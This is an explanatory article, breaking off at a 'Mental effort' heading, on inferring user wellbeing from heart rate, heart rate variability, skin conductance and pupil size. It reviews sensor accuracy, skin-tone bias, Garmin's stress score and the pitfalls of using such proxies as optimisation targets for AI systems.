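# Measuring User Wellbeing from Heart, Pupil and Voice Signals, and the Problems of Optimising for Them

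## Wellbeing, bodily arousal and the proposal to read one from the other

Physiological measurement of wellbeing is the attempt to tell how a person is doing from bodily signals, chiefly heart rate, pupil size, sweating and tone of voice. Psychologists have recorded such signals in laboratories for decades to study emotion. Watches, phones and cameras can now record several of them in daily life, and some AI developers have proposed using them to find out whether an app or a conversation with an AI system is good for the user. The main difficulty is that most of these signals track bodily arousal, which delight, fear and climbing stairs all increase.

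### Three senses of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for them. The term has no universally accepted definition (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*), but the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) gives national statistics offices a common division into affect, life evaluation and eudaimonia. Affect is what a person feels at a particular time. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, or of some part of it. Eudaimonia covers the sense that what one does is worthwhile, together with feeling competent, autonomous and able to grow. The OECD also includes income, health and safety in its wider wellbeing framework, but measures them separately.

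A person's wellbeing is often high in one of these senses and low in another. A rower in her hardest month of training will report pain and tiredness halfway through a session at six in the morning. That evening, she may say she is very satisfied with her life, and rate what she does as even more worthwhile. If she then injures her back and spends a month on the sofa, her momentary reports may well improve while her life satisfaction and sense of doing something worthwhile fall. An adviser who knew only her momentary reports would therefore tell her to give up rowing, even though she may be more satisfied with her life when she trains.

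Researchers measure each sense of wellbeing by asking people about it. For momentary feeling, they use momentary self-report, sending short questions to a person's phone several times a day. Surveys that cannot do this ask about a short recent period, and the OECD considers a recall period of about 24 hours the most accurate. For life satisfaction, researchers ask people to rate their life as a whole, or use a questionnaire such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, in which people say how far they agree that their life is close to ideal. By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries included a life satisfaction question in their national household surveys. To measure purpose, researchers ask people whether the things they do are worthwhile, but practice is less settled here. When the OECD reviewed its members' surveys, it found that countries had converged on a standard measure of life satisfaction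 but still differed in how they asked about affect and in what they counted as part of eudaimonia.

A pupil reading covers a few seconds and a heart rate reading perhaps a minute, so either could directly indicate at most momentary feeling. Satisfaction and purpose change more slowly, so inferring them would require many readings and separate evidence that the combined readings reflect them.

### Arousal, valence and the autonomic nervous system

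Psychologists commonly describe momentary feeling along two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Arousal is how activated the body and mind are, whether the experience is pleasant or not. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Contentment and gloom also differ in valence, but both are low in arousal.

The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, pupils and sweat glands without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for effort, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down and lets it recover. Each branch controls one of the pupil's two muscles. As *Background luminance effects on pupil size* describes, sympathetic activity activates the dilator muscle, which widens the pupil, and parasympathetic activity activates the sphincter muscle, which narrows it. A pupil can therefore widen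 because sympathetic activity has risen or because parasympathetic activity has fallen. The sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands of the palm. Both branches affect the heart, but researchers commonly use heart rate as an index of parasympathetic activity and skin conductance as an index of sympathetic activity, according to *Arousal Effects on Pupil Size, Heart Rate, and Skin Conductance* (Wang, Baird and colleagues, 2018).

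Arousal shows up first in these signals because the two branches of the autonomic nervous system adjust how much effort the body is ready for, and running towards something takes much the same preparation as running away from it.

Research going back to Hess and Polt in 1960 held that pupils widen at pleasant pictures and shrink at unpleasant ones, which would have made the pupil a gauge of valence. Bradley, Miccoli and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The pupil as a measure of emotional arousal and autonomic activation*. They showed 27 students 96 photographs of people, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The pleasant and unpleasant sets had equivalent ratings for arousal (5.5 and 5.9, against 3.4 for the neutral set) but very different ones for pleasure (7.0 and 2.4). Because light is the strongest everyday influence on the pupil, the experimenters converted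 the pictures to greyscale and equalised their brightness. Each picture stayed on the screen for six seconds while an infrared eye tracker followed the right pupil and electrodes recorded skin conductance and heartbeat.

After briefly narrowing in response to the new light, pupils grew wider for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones, with no statistically significant difference between pleasant and unpleasant. Among the pictures rated most arousing, pleasant and unpleasant ones produced equivalent changes. Skin conductance followed the same pattern, though the overall result for pleasant pictures was weaker and significant only on a one-tailed test. From the pupil and skin conductance recordings alone, a researcher could therefore have told that a student was looking at something emotionally arousing, but not whether the student liked it. Although the three sets of pictures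 were matched for brightness, the remaining brightness differences between individual pictures predicted pupil size far more strongly than skin conductance did.

Heart rate behaved differently. It slowed by an average of 1.76 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, about twice as much as for pleasant (0.87) or neutral ones (0.81). Because of results like these, a review passage in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists heart rate among the measures that follow valence, and skin conductance and pupil dilation among those that follow arousal. But the direction of the effect varies between experiments, so pleasure cannot simply be read from heart rate. In *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds*, which had ten people in its heart rate analysis, hearts beat faster for pleasant material than for unpleasant material, and slower for highly arousing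 material than for calm material. In *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2019), which used film clips, heart rate was lower during amusement than during anger, fear or a neutral clip, and the last three did not differ from one another. The studies used different materials and emotions, which may explain the reversal, but a device in someone's home would have no way to determine which pattern applied.

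Ordinary movement also makes it harder to infer wellbeing from bodily arousal. In a small pilot study of healthy young adults, *Autonomic Nervous System Activity in Young Subjects Exposed to Orthostatic Posture*, heart rate rose when people stood up but not when they looked at emotional pictures. Novelty is another complication, since even a neutral picture causes a modest rise in skin conductance the first time a person sees it, according to *Orienting and Emotional Perception*.

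A more ambitious hope was that each emotion might have its own pattern across the whole autonomic system, so that combining enough signals would distinguish fear, anger and joy. *Context-aware experience sampling* calls this the fingerprints hypothesis and contrasts it with the view that bodily activity really varies from one instance of anger to the next. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested the hypothesis in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many earlier studies. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that the pooled evidence did not confirm it.

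### Proxies, reliability and construct validity

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Its usefulness depends on its reliability and construct validity. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Construct validity is how well it measures what it is named after. A good bathroom scale is reliable because it gives the same weight twice in a row. If its maker relabels the dial "fitness", the scale is just as reliable but has poor construct validity, since a weightlifter and a sedentary office worker may weigh the same.

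Bodily signals are easy to relabel in this way. An eye tracker can measure pupil diameter many times a second with great consistency, and a "wellbeing score" computed from it would be just as consistent. However precise the sensor, that consistency would not show that the score measured wellbeing, and the picture experiments suggest it would mostly measure arousal.

Questionnaires need the same scrutiny. Since their first edition in 2013, the OECD guidelines have examined the reliability and construct validity of survey questions, including the effects of question order, survey method and cultural differences in how people use answer scales. Self-report does have one structural advantage over physiological measurement, because a question can specify which sense of wellbeing it is about, for example by asking people whether their life is worthwhile.

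### The proposal and its motive

Proponents of using bodily signals to measure wellbeing object that the measures software companies use now, such as clicks, time spent and thumbs-up ratings, are easy to collect but don't show whether someone is thriving. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* argues that developers train systems on engagement because it is easy to quantify, even though people engage out of outrage, envy, insecurity or compulsion as well as enjoyment. The Hume Initiative is a non-profit that publishes ethical guidelines for what it calls empathic AI, meaning technology designed to respond to cues of emotion. It wants developers to use those cues to distinguish good engagement from bad, and to optimise for emotional wellbeing.

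Explicit approval has a similar weakness. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* places user satisfaction among the least direct self-report measures and warns that people can be satisfied with tobacco products. Better questions exist, but they interrupt people, and few people will answer a survey after every conversation for a year. Sensors can collect data without interrupting anyone. A watch records a pulse all day, and a voice assistant receives the user's voice whether or not anyone analyses its tone.

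This abundance is especially attractive for machine learning. Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, a number that training pushes the system to increase. Training a language model on its users' long-term wellbeing requires such a number far more often than surveys can supply it. Alan Cowen, the founder of Hume AI, argued to VentureBeat in *New startup shows how emotion-detecting AI is intrinsically problematic* that search engines and recommendation systems already respond to people's emotions, because emotions influence what people click on. In his view, measuring emotional cues openly is the only way to know how those systems affect people.

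The argument is strongest as a criticism of engagement, because it shows that clicks are a poor proxy for wellbeing. Evidence is still needed on whether bodily arousal is a better one, since outrage can raise a person's heart rate just as easily as it can lead them to click.

### How the Hume Initiative ranks proxies

The Initiative accepts that no single measure is perfect and recommends several complementary ones. It considers wellbeing subjective, so it treats self-report as the most direct kind of measure. It also lists three tiers of "objective proxies", which include prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality of speech, as distinct from the words) and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between successive heartbeats).

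| Tier | Objective proxies in the list |
|---|---|
| 1, day-to-day measures | Expressive behaviour (facial expression, laughter, prosody, language, movement); harmful behaviour such as self-harm or substance abuse |
| 2, longer-term measures | Physical health, including sleep quality; attainment of goals; job loss, poverty and incarceration; accuracy of beliefs |
| 3, less direct measures | Pupil dilation, sweating and heart rate variability |

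The top two tiers differ mostly in timescale. The bottom tier reflects a judgement about quality. The Initiative describes autonomic signals as "highly context dependent" and says that developers must interpret them with care. The picture experiments independently support that judgement.

The high ranking of expressive behaviour is harder to assess. The Initiative justifies it on the grounds that developers can record expression more often than self-report and without asking, and that people have less opportunity to flatter themselves or give the answer a researcher seems to want. A pulse sensor has the same advantages, so they cannot explain why voice ranks two tiers above heart rate variability. Expression also depends on context. The Initiative itself notes that a triumphant shout suits a football field but not a comedy club, and that sadness at a funeral is not a sign of poor wellbeing.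 A better reason for the ranking might be that laughter and tone of voice carry some information about valence, which pupils and sweat largely lack. That claim needs evidence, but the list gives no figures on how closely any of its proxies agrees with what people report.

Cowen also had a commercial interest in emotion measurement. VentureBeat reported at Hume AI's launch that he had established the Initiative, that the company sold tools for measuring emotion from face, voice and language, and that its customers had to follow the Initiative's guidelines. In April 2022 he was both executive director of the non-profit and chief executive of the company, according to Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots' *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022). He has since left for Google DeepMind, as eWeek reported in *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), and Hume AI now describes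 its business as data and evaluation for voice AI. The ethics committee included outsiders, among them the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner and Ben Bland, who chaired a working group on standards for empathic AI. Still, the founder's company sold the kind of measurement that the Initiative places in its top tier, which is a reason to look for independent evidence on voice. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat that the guidelines were worded so loosely that a developer who did not care about manipulation could justify almost anything under them.

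### Research, alarms and optimisation targets

How good a signal has to be depends on what someone does with it.

Researchers can use the signal to compare groups. A team might record skin conductance in 500 people using one version of an app and 500 using another. Random errors in individual readings largely cancel out in the averages, so a rough measure can still be informative. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if one version has a darker screen, its users' pupils will be a little wider, and adding participants will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The Hume Initiative asks developers to run randomised comparisons of this kind before deployment, since observation alone cannot show that an app caused a change in wellbeing, and to continue tracking afterwards. For a high-risk application with more than a million daily users, it recommends at least four measures of wellbeing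 on at least 10,000 randomly chosen users every day. At least three of the four must come from the upper two tiers, so a developer could not meet the standard with heart, pupil and sweat readings alone.

An alarm concerns one person at one moment, so averages don't help. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 conversations involve a user in serious distress, and that a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve will be right. That may be acceptable if the alarm leads to a gentle question, which also lets the user correct a mistake, but unacceptable if it leads to a call to the police.

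An optimisation target is a measure that a system or company actively tries to raise, by training or by choosing between designs. A company that compares two versions of an app is doing research, but if it then routinely ships whichever scored higher, the score has become a target. Construct validity matters most when a measure is used as a target. Researchers establish that smiles or calm voices go with good experiences by studying people whom nobody was steering towards either, and the association may not hold once a system works to produce them, a failure known as over-optimisation. The Hume Initiative partly anticipates this by asking that gains on one measure should not worsen others, and that training towards positive emotion should leave people's emotional variety intact. Its founder's company described the aim of its own conversational voice product more simply. According to the critical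 essay *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, the launch announcement said the product was trained "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction".

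## Heart rate, heart rate variability and sweating

Each heartbeat starts in the sinoatrial node, a patch of tissue that would fire 60 to 100 times a minute without input from nerves. The parasympathetic branch slows the node down and the sympathetic branch speeds it up, so heart rate alone can't show how much each branch contributed (van der Mee, 2023, *Psychophysiology in the digital age*). To separate them, researchers also measure variation in the time between beats, which mainly reflects the parasympathetic branch, and sweating, which reflects the sympathetic branch. These measures demand more of the sensor than heart rate does.

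### Electrodes on the chest

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each time the main chambers contract, the voltage spikes sharply, forming the R-peak. Software finds these peaks and measures the time between neighbouring ones in milliseconds. Dividing 60,000 by the average interval gives the heart rate in beats per minute.

A chest strap holds electrodes against the skin with an elastic band and detects the same spikes. Its readings are so close to those of a clinical ECG that researchers often test watches against a strap. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the Polar H10 strap differed from an ECG by 0.1 to 0.2 beats per minute on average. The limits of agreement, the range that holds about 95% of the differences between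 two devices, were −0.7 to 0.5 beats per minute. Straps also time beats accurately. *A Systematic Review of Chest-Worn Sensors in Cardiac Assessment* lists a comparison by Rogers and colleagues in which average beat intervals at rest agreed with the ECG to within about 2 milliseconds.

The main problem with straps is poor contact with the skin. A dry or loose electrode produces gaps and false spikes, which is why *Effects of Vibroacoustic Stimulation on Psychological, Physiological, and Cognitive Stress* dampened the strap's electrode before each use. Straps also press and rub when people wear them for hours, so most everyday monitoring relies on watches and rings.

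### Light at the wrist and finger

Watches and rings use photoplethysmography (PPG). A small lamp, usually green in a watch, shines into the skin, and a detector beside it measures how much light comes back. Blood absorbs green light, so the returning light dips whenever a pulse of blood reaches the small vessels under the sensor. The dips are much smaller than the steady signal from the surrounding tissue, so software filters that signal out, then finds the dips and times them.

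Because the dips are small, other changes easily swamp them. Moving an arm shifts the sensor and pushes blood around, and a loose band lets the sensor slide. Hung and colleagues also list sweat under the sensor and changes in contact pressure as sources of error. But when the wearer sits still, the heart rate reading is good. *Pulse vs. R-R Interval* (Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues, 2026) compared a Garmin Forerunner 955 watch with an ECG in 23 healthy adults who breathed in time with a metronome. When they lay down, the watch read 0.5 beats per minute too high on average, with limits of agreement of −2.4 to 3.4. When they sat, the limits were wider, at −6.4 to 5.3.

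Small changes in heart rate can be hard to interpret even when the measurement is accurate. Casanova-Lizón and colleagues repeated each measurement within the session and calculated that two readings from one person had to differ by about 6 or 7 beats per minute to exceed ordinary variation. The ECG needed nearly as large a difference, because much of that variation came from the heart itself. Bradley and colleagues showed students unpleasant pictures, which slowed their hearts by less than 2 beats per minute. They detected this by averaging over many pictures and students, but an app that compared two readings from one user would miss it.

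The sensor is less reliable in daily life. *Right Place, Right Time*, a preprint by Amin Sinichi and colleagues, compared a Garmin Vivosmart 4 with a portable ECG in 62 people going about their day. The two devices agreed best when people were asleep or sitting or lying still, and agreement varied notably between people. The researchers also trained models to identify reliable five-minute stretches from the watch's own data, which would let an app discard the rest. For heart rate, the models reached an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 would mean that they found every reliable stretch and accepted no unreliable ones.

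*Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* compared four wearables and found that their heart rate readings were similar during rest and mental tasks but differed widely during physical activity. *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement Under Transient States* found that every wrist device it tested became less accurate when movement began or heart rate changed sharply. Averaging over a longer window reduced the error, but it would also blur a brief reaction, such as one to a single sentence from a chatbot.

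Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs green light, so in darker skin less light reaches the blood and the pulse in the returning light is weaker. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which signal quality dropped by up to 15% from the lightest skin type to the darkest, and by over 60% from normal weight to severe obesity. In the study's own test of four watches on 58 adults, errors varied more among people with darker skin or a higher body mass index, though only four participants had the darkest skin type in the sample.

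How much a weaker signal affects the accuracy of a heart rate reading depends on what the wearer is doing. Hung and colleagues had 25 young adults wear a Fitbit Charge 5 and a chest strap, first at rest and then on an exercise bike. They grouped participants by the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its colour and its reaction to sunlight. The table gives the Fitbit's average error in beats per minute.

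| Skin tone | Rest | Light exercise | Moderate exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (types 1–2) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Medium (types 3–4) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Dark (types 5–6) | 3.0 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

For dark-skinned participants during hard exercise, the Fitbit's errors had a standard deviation of 26.5, much larger than the average error. This suggests that the device was often roughly right but occasionally very wrong.

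Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured skin colour with an instrument instead of judging it by eye and found something similar. Among their 28 participants, darker skin did not predict a larger average error on an Apple Watch or a Garmin band, and on a third device it added only about one beat per minute. But this analysis excluded extreme errors, which made up 1 to 3% of readings. The 36% of participants with dark skin accounted for 56 to 62% of those errors. Average error can therefore be similar across skin tones even when the worst readings come mostly from darker-skinned users.

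These results suggest that skin tone makes little difference to heart rate readings when someone is sitting quietly with a phone. They leave open whether it affects readings of heart rate variability, which depend on finer timing. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a review, describes the effect of pigmentation on heart rate variability readings as underexplored.

### Face cameras

A camera can detect a pulse without touching the person. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes two methods. One works like PPG but uses room light instead of a lamp. The colour of the face changes very slightly with each beat, so software averages the skin colour in each frame, separates the pulse from other colour changes and calculates its rate. The other tracks the tiny movement of the head as the heart pumps blood into it. In early tests, the colour method came within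 about 5 beats per minute of a finger sensor, and the movement method had an error of 2.2% against an ECG.

In later studies, accuracy depends heavily on the video. *Robust and Generalizable Heart Rate Estimation via Deep Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025) contrasts two fairly simple test sets, with 10 and 42 people and little variation in lighting, with a harder one called MMPD. The 33 people in MMPD sit still, turn their heads, talk and walk under four kinds of lighting. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) reports an average heart rate error of 1.01 beats per minute on two other datasets combined. *SAMA* (2026), which tests a method on five public datasets, still reports errors above 8 beats per minute on handheld phone video, which is what an app would usually get from someone talking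 to a voice assistant.

Lighting is a problem because it changes the colour of a face on video far more than blood does. A film playing on the screen can cause such changes, and so can a camera that adjusts its own exposure. This also makes it difficult to check whether a method works equally well on all skin tones. *SAMA* gives an average error of 5.5 beats per minute for a participant with type III skin and 10.2 for one with type IV, but these two people differed in other ways too. When the researchers later tried to estimate skin colour from the videos, the values mostly reflected exposure and white balance, and light-skinned people in dim light appeared dark-skinned. They concluded that skin colour has to be measured with proper instruments at the time of recording. Their datasets contained almost no dark-skinned people, so the overall error figures are weak evidence of how well the method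 would work for them.

### Heart rate variability

For short recordings, the usual measure of heart rate variability (HRV) is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences between beat intervals. To calculate it for n intervals, subtract each interval from the next, square the results, average them and take the square root:

RMSSD = √[ Σ (next interval − this interval)² / (n − 1) ]

Suppose a sensor records four intervals between heartbeats: 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds. Their average is 817.5 milliseconds, which gives a heart rate of about 73 beats a minute. The successive differences are +50, −60 and +40. Their squares average about 2,567, and the square root of that average, the RMSSD, is about 51 milliseconds.

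Now suppose the sensor detects the beat between the second and third intervals 30 milliseconds late. The intervals become 800, 880, 760 and 830. Their total has not changed, so the heart rate is still about 73. But the differences become +80, −120 and +70, and the RMSSD rises to about 93 milliseconds.

A single late beat matters much less in a longer recording. In two minutes at the same heart rate and variability, it would raise the RMSSD only from about 51 to 52. Small errors on every beat distort the RMSSD more. Each successive difference depends on the timing of three beats and counts the middle one twice, so independent random errors add six times their variance to the square of the RMSSD. If those errors have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, a true RMSSD of 51 is measured as about 70, and a true value of 20 as about 53.

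PPG is prone to such errors because the pulse wave at the wrist is rounded and lacks the sharp spike of an ECG. The wave also takes time to travel from the heart to the wrist, and this delay changes with the state of the arteries. Casanova-Lizón and colleagues therefore call the watch's measure pulse rate variability. In their test, the limits of agreement for RMSSD ran from −43% to +52% when participants lay down and from −41% to +118% when they sat. A healthy person's resting HRV normally varies by about 10 to 12% from day to day. The watch also tended to read too low in people with high HRV, so it could make a relaxed person look tired.

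Yet the watch's repeated measurements within the session agreed well with each other, so it was fairly reliable even though it was a poor substitute for the ECG in any one person. Users often defend their watches by saying that trends matter more than exact values, and this result partly supports them. But the result comes from a single laboratory session and does not show how well the watch tracks someone over weeks.

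Accuracy varies between devices. *Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment* cites earlier tests of SDNN, an HRV measure that is the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats. The average error was 29% for recent Apple Watches and 14% for a Garmin Venu 2S. Conditions for optical sensors are best during sleep, because the wearer hardly moves. In *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, Dial, Hollander and colleagues compared five wearables with an ECG in 13 adults over 536 nights. Two Oura rings agreed best with the ECG on HRV, followed by a WHOOP band and a Polar watch, and a Garmin Fenix 6 did notably worse.

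During the day the errors can be much larger. In *Right Place, Right Time*, the watch estimated average heart rate reasonably well but HRV less well. A sports technology blog's account of the preprint, The5krunner's *62 Garmin Devices Failed to Track HRV Accurately Against a Clinical ECG* (2026), reports RMSSD errors of more than 100 milliseconds for some participants. The watch read too high for some people and too low for others, so no single correction would fix the errors.

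HRV falls when a person is under strain because the parasympathetic branch becomes less active. According to van der Mee, signals from this branch affect the heart's pacemaker in less than a second, while sympathetic signals take more than three. Quick changes from one beat to the next therefore mostly reflect parasympathetic activity. When that activity drops, the heart beats faster and more evenly, and RMSSD goes down.

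But many other things also change HRV. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so slow, deep breathing usually raises RMSSD, and people can use it to raise their score on purpose. Standing up normally lowers RMSSD. Alcohol and infections with fever tend to lower it too, and the effect of an evening's drinking often lasts all night. HRV also declines with age and tends to be higher in people who are fit. Casanova-Lizón and colleagues mention elite athletes with resting values above 150 milliseconds. They controlled their participants' breathing and posture and asked them to avoid alcohol, caffeine and hard exercise for 24 hours beforehand. An app can't control these conditions, so a low reading on Saturday morning could be due to a distressing conversation the night before or to three glasses of wine.

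This is a reason to compare each person's readings with their own earlier readings, taken under the same conditions. A reading taken over a minute or two of lying still after waking is more informative than an average over a whole day that includes meals, meetings and climbing stairs.

### The LF/HF ratio

Some researchers and product makers go further and claim to measure the "balance" between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches. They split the variation in the intervals between heartbeats into frequency bands. High-frequency power (HF) covers 0.15 to 0.4 hertz, or 9 to 24 cycles a minute, which is the usual range of breathing. Low-frequency power (LF) covers slower rhythms, from 0.04 to 0.15 hertz. In the traditional interpretation, LF represents sympathetic activity and HF represents parasympathetic activity, so a high LF/HF ratio indicates stress.

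Critics dispute this reading mainly because parasympathetic activity also contributes a good deal to LF, partly through the reflex that keeps blood pressure steady. Breathing can also shift power between the bands. When a person slows her breathing from 15 breaths a minute to 6, its frequency falls from 0.25 to 0.1 hertz, which moves it from the HF band into the LF band. Her LF/HF ratio rises as if she were stressed, though she may be doing a relaxation exercise.

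The idea of balance is itself doubtful, because it assumes that one branch becomes less active when the other becomes more active. Van der Mee describes an alternative model by Berntson, Cacioppo and Quigley, in which each branch varies independently and both can be active at once. A single ratio cannot represent two independent quantities, since it can be the same when both are high and when both are low.

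Consumer sensors add measurement error. *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* compared a Garmin watch with a Polar ECG monitor and found poor agreement on LF/HF and most other HRV measures, though in only five people. To measure sympathetic activity from the heart, researchers can use the pre-ejection period, the short delay between the electrical start of a contraction and the opening of the aortic valve. This requires an additional chest recording that a watch cannot make, so sweating is easier to measure.

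### Skin conductance

Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, so electrodermal activity is one of the purest measures of sympathetic activity. The sensor applies a tiny voltage between two electrodes on the skin. Sweat conducts electricity, so more current flows when the glands become active. The sensor reports this as skin conductance, in microsiemens.

A skin conductance recording has a slow part and a fast part. The skin conductance level drifts over minutes, and researchers usually average it over a period and compare it with a baseline. Skin conductance responses are brief peaks that typically begin one to three seconds after something startling or important. Some peaks have no identifiable trigger, and researchers count these per minute. A higher level and more frequent peaks both indicate more sympathetic activity.

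Temperature matters because people also sweat to cool down. A warm room raises the skin conductance level over several minutes, whatever the person is feeling, and cold, dry skin can weaken skin conductance responses. An app that compared a user's conversations in July with those in January might find a difference caused mostly by the weather. Counting fast peaks reduces this problem, since rooms warm up slowly, but a shifting electrode can also produce peaks.

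Skin conductance readings also depend on where the sensor is placed. Laboratories usually attach electrodes to the palm or fingers, where sweat glands are dense and respond strongly to emotion. People can't comfortably type or wash their hands with electrodes on their fingers, so wearable devices measure at the wrist. The wrist has fewer sweat glands, and cooling accounts for more of their activity, so its signal is usually weaker and may not show small responses that appear on the palm. *Putting the usability of wearable technology in forensic psychiatry to the test* describes skin conductance from the Empatica E4, a research wristband, as useful for strong and sustained stressors. This doesn't show that the wristband can detect a moment of irritation during a chat.

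### Garmin's stress score

Garmin watches use heart measurements, but not sweat, to calculate a stress score from 0 to 100. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* defines 0 to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and 76 to 100 as high.

Published descriptions outline the calculation. The optical sensor on the back of the watch times the wearer's pulse. Software from Firstbeat, a Finnish company, then combines heart rate and HRV, according to a Garmin statement in Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress*. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* explains that the software also takes account of each wearer's physiological norm. This is presumably why Garmin asks people to wear the watch in bed, when their stress level is usually lowest. Researchers receive one stress value for every three minutes.

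Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* that the watch stops producing a score when it detects physical activity, because exercise would otherwise look like stress. They warn that posture and time of day may still affect the result. A daily average also covers only the moments when the wearer was still enough, so it may miss a stressful hour that someone spent on her feet. Earlier activity may still raise the score, because the heart does not return to its resting rate as soon as a person sits down. Hsu and colleagues had 52 nurses wear the watches for 90 days and found that every extra 1,000 steps in a day went with a score about one point higher, though busy days may also have been more stressful.

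The companies keep the formula secret, so nobody outside them can check how much weight it gives to heart rate and HRV, or how it sets the personal norm. Garmin's HRV feature also did not let Casanova-Lizón and colleagues export the intervals between pulses, so they copied the results by hand from the watch's screen. The software can also change during a study. Mulholland and colleagues received three Garmin updates during theirs and could not refuse them.

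Without a published formula, researchers have to decide how to interpret the scores. Wetherell, Williams and Doran (2024), in *Assessing the psychobiological demands of high-fidelity training in pre-hospital emergency medicine*, took any score above 25 as a sign of sympathetic dominance. The study of physicians counted only scores above 50 as stress, on the ground that some arousal is normal and necessary for work. A score of 40 would therefore count as sympathetic dominance in the first study and as ordinary working arousal in the second. The threshold of 25 also depends on the assumption that sympathetic activity rises as parasympathetic activity falls, which is the same assumption that makes the LF/HF ratio doubtful.

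Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) directly tested Garmin's stress score in the laboratory in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*. After a pilot study with 29 people, they preregistered their main study, committing to a plan in advance. Sixty people wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 and a Polar chest strap while resting and while doing mentally stressful tasks. The Garmin score differed significantly between stress and rest and correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the strap, so it was measuring something real about the body's response.

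The Garmin score was much worse at measuring how stressed people felt. Heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress of all the physiological measures in this experiment, while the Garmin score had only marginal predictive value, even though its secret formula uses heart rate as an input. The experiment was also an easy test for the watch, because the researchers chose when the stress occurred. Results have been less favourable when people report on their stress in daily life.

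Studies of people at work have had mixed results. Wetherell and colleagues followed 27 doctors and paramedics through a two-week emergency medicine course that included a simulated mass shooting and water rescues. The Garmin scores differed across days, and physiological responses were generally highest on days participants found more demanding. This is encouraging, although some of those days were also physically hard. The nurses on night shifts scored about 12 points lower than those on day shifts, but only seven of the 52 worked nights. The researchers had not asked the nurses how stressed they felt, so the lower scores may reflect calmer shifts or the time of day.

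## Pupil size

The pupil is the opening in the iris, the coloured part of the eye, and a camera can measure it without touching the person. It widens when people concentrate, are surprised or feel strong emotion. Its response to light is usually much larger, so most of the work in pupillometry (the measurement of pupil size) goes into separating the effects of light from those of mental state.

### Light and near focus

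Two muscles control the size of the pupil. The sphincter encircles the pupil and narrows it, and the dilator, whose fibres run outwards like spokes, widens it. According to *Pupillometry* (Mathôt, 2018), a review of the field, the pupil's diameter can range from about 2 to 8 millimetres. The widest pupil therefore lets in about 16 times as much light as the narrowest.

When a screen brightens, the pupil doesn't react for about a fifth of a second. It then narrows quickly and reaches its smallest size after about a second and a half. When the light goes off, the pupil can take many seconds to recover, and after intense blue light it stays slightly narrow for minutes. A bright page can therefore affect pupil measurements after the user has left it.

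Looking at something close also narrows the pupil. Mathôt recorded his own pupils as he shifted his gaze from a point about 2 metres away to one about 10 centimetres away. They reached their smallest size within about two seconds, and took about as long to recover when he looked back. Glancing from a monitor to a phone held near the face may also narrow the pupils, but by less.

### How small the psychological effects are

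A sudden noise makes the pupil widen briefly, peaking after half a second to a second. Widening from mental effort or emotion is slower and lasts longer. Both responses are usually small compared with the effect of light. The table compares some of these effects, assuming a 4-millimetre pupil to convert percentages into millimetres.

| Cause | Change in diameter |
|---|---|
| The pupil's whole range | about 6 mm |
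| Darkening the background around a target on a screen | 0.9 mm |
| An unusually large response to laboratory pictures (20%) | 0.8 mm |
| Attending to something bright or dark without looking at it (under 1% to about 5%) | up to 0.2 mm |
| Hearing a tone in dim light (about 1%) | 0.04 mm |

The figure for darkening the background comes from *Investigating causal effects of pupil size on visual discrimination* (2024), in which the average pupil measured 2.07 millimetres with a bright background and 2.98 millimetres with a dark one. The figure for tones comes from *Challenges in using pupil dilation responses to sounds as a reliable alternative* (2025), which found no significant widening in brighter light. The other figures come from Mathôt's review. He points out that laboratories use mild stimuli for ethical reasons, and that real terror would presumably widen the pupil more.

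### Mental effort

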